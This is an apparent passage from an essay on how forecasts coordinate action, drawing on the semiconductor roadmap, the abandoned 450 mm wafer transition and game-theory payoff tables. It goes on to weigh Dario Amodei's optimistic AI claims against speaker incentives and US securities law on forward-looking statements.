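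Eleven working groups each covered one part of the job, so suppliers could find their own work in the plan. The roadmap gave a date for each generation of chips. For 1998, it projected features 0.25 micrometres wide and a processing cost of $3.80 per square centimetre, with 35% of that going to lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. A company that made lithography machines could therefore work out six years ahead what its customers would need, and that they would want to spend about $1.33 per square centimetre on lithography.

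The companies also had a reason to keep pace, because Intel needed suppliers' machines to produce new chips, and the suppliers needed chipmakers who were ready to use those machines. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the two companies, with the chipmaker's first.

| | Supplier builds the machine | Supplier waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker builds the factory | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
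| Chipmaker waits | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the chipmaker thinks the supplier will build with probability p. The chipmaker expects 4p − 2(1 − p) from building and 1 from waiting, so it should build if p is above one half. The same is true for the supplier. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will build, both wait, and anyone who predicted no progress was right. If a roadmap raises both estimates to 60%, both build, and the roadmap turns out to be right.

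In the earlier example of two AI companies, each did better by racing, whether or not the other raced. A forecast that everyone would be careful couldn't have changed that, however many people believed it. Shared expectations help when each company wants to do something as long as the others do it too.

#### How much did the roadmap achieve?

The 1992 roadmap was wrong in both directions. It projected features of 100 nanometres for 2007, but that year Intel launched chips made with a process it labelled 45-nanometre (though such labels had stopped matching any single measurement). It also projected 16-gigabit memory chips, while the chips of 2007 held one or two gigabits. The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) shows that chip technology improved faster in the late 1990s, which is consistent with companies competing to beat the schedule.

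Some of this progress would have happened anyway. By Spencer and Seidel's figures, productivity rose by 25% to 30% a year for nearly three decades, and the first national roadmap came near the end of that period. Wally Rhines, an industry veteran quoted in Bits&Chips, thinks Moore's law is one case of a general learning curve, in which costs fall as people repeat a task. Solar cells and batteries have also become steadily cheaper. The roadmap probably helped to keep the trend going by getting suppliers ready at the same time, but it can't explain all of it.

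### The larger wafers that never came

The same industry also produced a forecast that failed. Chipmakers cut chips from round slices of silicon called wafers, and about once a decade they had moved to a larger size. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for 2012 to start the move from 300 to 450 millimetres, according to *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition*. They were three of the most powerful companies in the business, and they had promised to work with suppliers.

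The date passed. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Happened To 450mm?* reports that equipment makers were still waiting for a firm decision, although Nikon had joined a $350 million project to develop a machine. The companies' research consortium wound down its work at the end of 2016. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) quotes the analyst Dan Hutcheson, who thought the idea was "probably dead for another five to 10 years".

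Suppliers lacked a profit from the switch to 450 mm wafers. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so if a machine handled as many wafers an hour as before, chipmakers would need fewer than half as many machines for the same output. Suppliers would have had to pay for new designs and might then have sold fewer machines. DV Hardware quotes Hutcheson as saying that equipment companies generally didn't want the change after their experience with the previous one. This is like cutting the supplier's 4 to 0 in the table above, so that the supplier does better by waiting even if the chipmaker is certain to build. In 2012, chipmakers tried to change this by investing in ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, but ASML paused its 450 mm work the next year. Weak demand also mattered, since chipmakers didn't need a large increase in capacity.

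Forecasts about AI's computing power have much of the support the chip roadmap had. AI companies sign dated contracts with chipmakers and power companies, and each party earns money by delivering. Forecasts about AI's benefits mostly lack this support. Nobody has told hospitals how many trial sites they need by 2029 for Amodei's forecast about diseases to come true, and a regulator earns nothing by approving a drug sooner. So expectations are more likely to speed up AI itself than the benefits people hope for.

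### Why state a hope at all?

Amodei defends hopeful visions more generally. Near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that fear can motivate people but "it's not enough: we need hope as well" (quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*). He wants to describe an outcome in which everyone is better off, so that people have a reason to put their quarrels aside.

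The payoff table supports him up to a point. Suppose a vision convinces both companies that success together is worth 10 instead of 4. Building now is worthwhile if 10p − 2(1 − p) is above 1, so p only has to be above one quarter. Neither company has become more confident in the other, but each can accept worse odds because the payoff is larger. A hope can therefore make cooperation worth attempting even if it contains no forecast.

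This works only if people have to cooperate to get the prize. If the first company to build powerful AI could cure cancer alone and keep most of the profit, describing the cure more vividly would also make racing more attractive. To discourage racing, Amodei has to persuade people that it puts the prize at risk, and much of his writing on danger tries to do that. In his January 2026 essay, which Axios summarises, he doubts that our political and social systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

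EDRM's writer goes further and overstates the case by saying that people never make progress by focusing on everything that can go wrong. Flying became much safer partly because investigators spent decades studying crashes.

### Discounting for the speaker's interest

Optimistic claims can also make money for the people who state them. In the 2024 essay, Amodei gave this as one reason he had said little about AI's benefits. He worried that AI companies could look like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the risks. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for praising what you own, and he disliked AI leaders who talked like prophets leading people to salvation. Two years later, ahead of Anthropic's share offering, he told investors that four groups of diseases would soon be relics of the past.

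EDRM's writer rejects the view that the essay is *only* a sales pitch, and nothing in the essay requires that view. But someone can sincerely make a claim that also serves their interests, and the claim can still be right. According to Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore designed his law partly to sell chips and beat competitors, and he and his colleagues promoted it because Intel depended on other companies' equipment. Although the law served these commercial interests, chips did keep improving.

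One way to allow for a speaker's stake in a claim is to ask how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader gives an outcome a 10% chance and then hears two people predict it. The percentages for how likely each person is to make the prediction are invented.

| Speaker | Would predict it if it were going to happen | Would predict it if it weren't | Reader's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
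| Expert with nothing to gain | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Executive selling shares | 90% | 75% | 12% |

The expert's statement multiplies the odds of the outcome by 60/15, or 4, and the executive's by 90/75, or 1.2. The executive's statement is therefore very weak evidence, but it still makes the outcome slightly more likely. People who reject a claim because a company benefits from it mistakenly treat such a statement as evidence against the outcome.

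Readers should discount an interested speaker's word much more than evidence that others can check. A trial in which a drug worked is equally strong evidence whether Amodei or a critic cites it. But an interested speaker may choose the best trial and leave out five bad ones, so a reader should look for what is missing. The same applies to critics. Dave Ricks, who doubted the forecast about diseases, runs a company that sells medicines for some of those diseases.

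Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Amodei's warnings about AI are weaker evidence than they look. They seem to go against his interests, since they invite regulation and could frighten customers, but a warning that AI could be immensely dangerous also implies that it is immensely powerful, which investors may like to hear.

### What US securities law protects

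American law on selling shares draws some of the same distinctions, because investors sue when a company's promises fail. It treats four kinds of statement roughly as follows, with invented examples:

| Kind of statement | Example | Usual treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague praise, or "puffery" | Our AI will transform medicine | Too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, so rarely a basis for a claim |
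| Opinion | We believe our AI is the best at designing drugs | Can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides important facts about its basis |
| Forecast about the business | We expect $2 billion in drug revenue in 2029 | Often protected if the company gives meaningful warnings |
| Present fact | Our AI designed a drug that has passed phase 2 | Can be false, and a warning about the future doesn't excuse it |

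The main case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion, even one that begins with "I think," can mislead people if the speaker leaves out facts showing that its basis is much weaker than investors would expect, such as the fact that the speaker never asked a lawyer.

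Congress created a "safe harbor" for forecasts in 1995. Under the U.S. Code, a company isn't liable to investors for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could change the result. The company is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Forward-looking statements include financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them. A prediction that cancer will disappear may not qualify, since it concerns the world's health more than one company's business.

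The safe harbor doesn't cover statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provides otherwise, and it applies only to companies that already file regular reports. Another part of the U.S. Code repeats the exclusion for claims under the Securities Act of 1933. Amodei's video for investors therefore seems to fall outside the safe harbor.

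Anthropic would still have other defences. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes an older court doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which adequate warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Private companies can use it too. According to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, a 1979 SEC rule also protects forecasts in documents filed with the agency, unless the company lacked a reasonable basis for them or didn't make them in good faith. That rule probably fits the founders' letter in the prospectus better than the video.

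Courts have disagreed about what makes a warning meaningful. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against the medical company Baxter proceed because it couldn't yet tell whether Baxter had warned investors about the main risks it faced at the time. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the decision made many people fear that companies could no longer rely on the safe harbor. Horwich, in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, argues that meaningful warnings protect even a forecast the speaker knew was false, because the statute lists the warnings and the speaker's lack of knowledge as separate defences.

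*Asher* is also useful outside court. The condition "if managed well" gives readers no factor to check, whereas "if most trials take less than three years" gives them one. But a claim's legal safety is a poor guide to how informative it is, because the vaguest statements are often the safest. The law also rewards long lists of warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the filing mentions "existential risk to humanity". A company's lawyers would want many of those 90 pages whatever its leaders believed, so the page count is weak evidence of how worried the leaders are.

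### Would these checks have ruled out good ideas?

A defender of bold visions could object that few great projects began with a complete list of actors and mechanisms. If people had demanded one, those projects might never have started.

In May 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, the United States had sent one person into space, for 15 minutes. NASA didn't choose its method of landing until the following year. Kennedy accurately presented his proposal as a commitment, asking the country to "commit itself to achieving the goal". He said who would act and by when, and Congress supplied the money. He could set the goal without knowing how NASA would land, but he would have needed to know much more about that to give a 90% chance of success.

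Vannevar Bush's vision is a harder test because it named no one who would carry it out. In a 1945 essay, Bush, an American engineer, imagined a desk called the memex that would store its owner's books and papers on microfilm and let the owner link documents together. He gave no date or probability, and microfilm turned out to be the wrong technology. But Douglas Engelbart read the essay as a young man, and in 1968 he demonstrated linked documents on a computer screen. Hudson remarks in *Sociology of Expectations* that Bush seems to have predicted the internet partly because he inspired people who built it.

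Most of Bush's essay would pass as a description of what could happen. A few sentences would fail the checks, such as one saying that wholly new forms of encyclopedia "will appear", because he had no way of knowing whether or when anyone would make them. Changing "will" to "could" would have weakened the essay very little, and Engelbart would probably have found it just as interesting. The requirement to name actors and mechanisms applies only to forecasts, so people can still express hopes without naming them.

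Funders may still treat the word "hope" as a reason to refuse money. They can avoid this by asking for a mechanism only for the next step. Engelbart's funders in the 1960s paid for a laboratory, and nobody had to explain to them how billions of people would use the web. Bush's success is also not evidence that such visions usually work, because people have forgotten most of the ones that led nowhere.

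The chip industry's international roadmap openly marked the steps that had no known solution. Its tables were white where solutions existed, yellow where companies were pursuing them and red where there were none, according to Semiconductor Digest. One edition included a warning that most of the red areas were no more than five years away. Someone who hopes for an end to cancer by 2036 could publish a similar table, with one-year drug trials in red.
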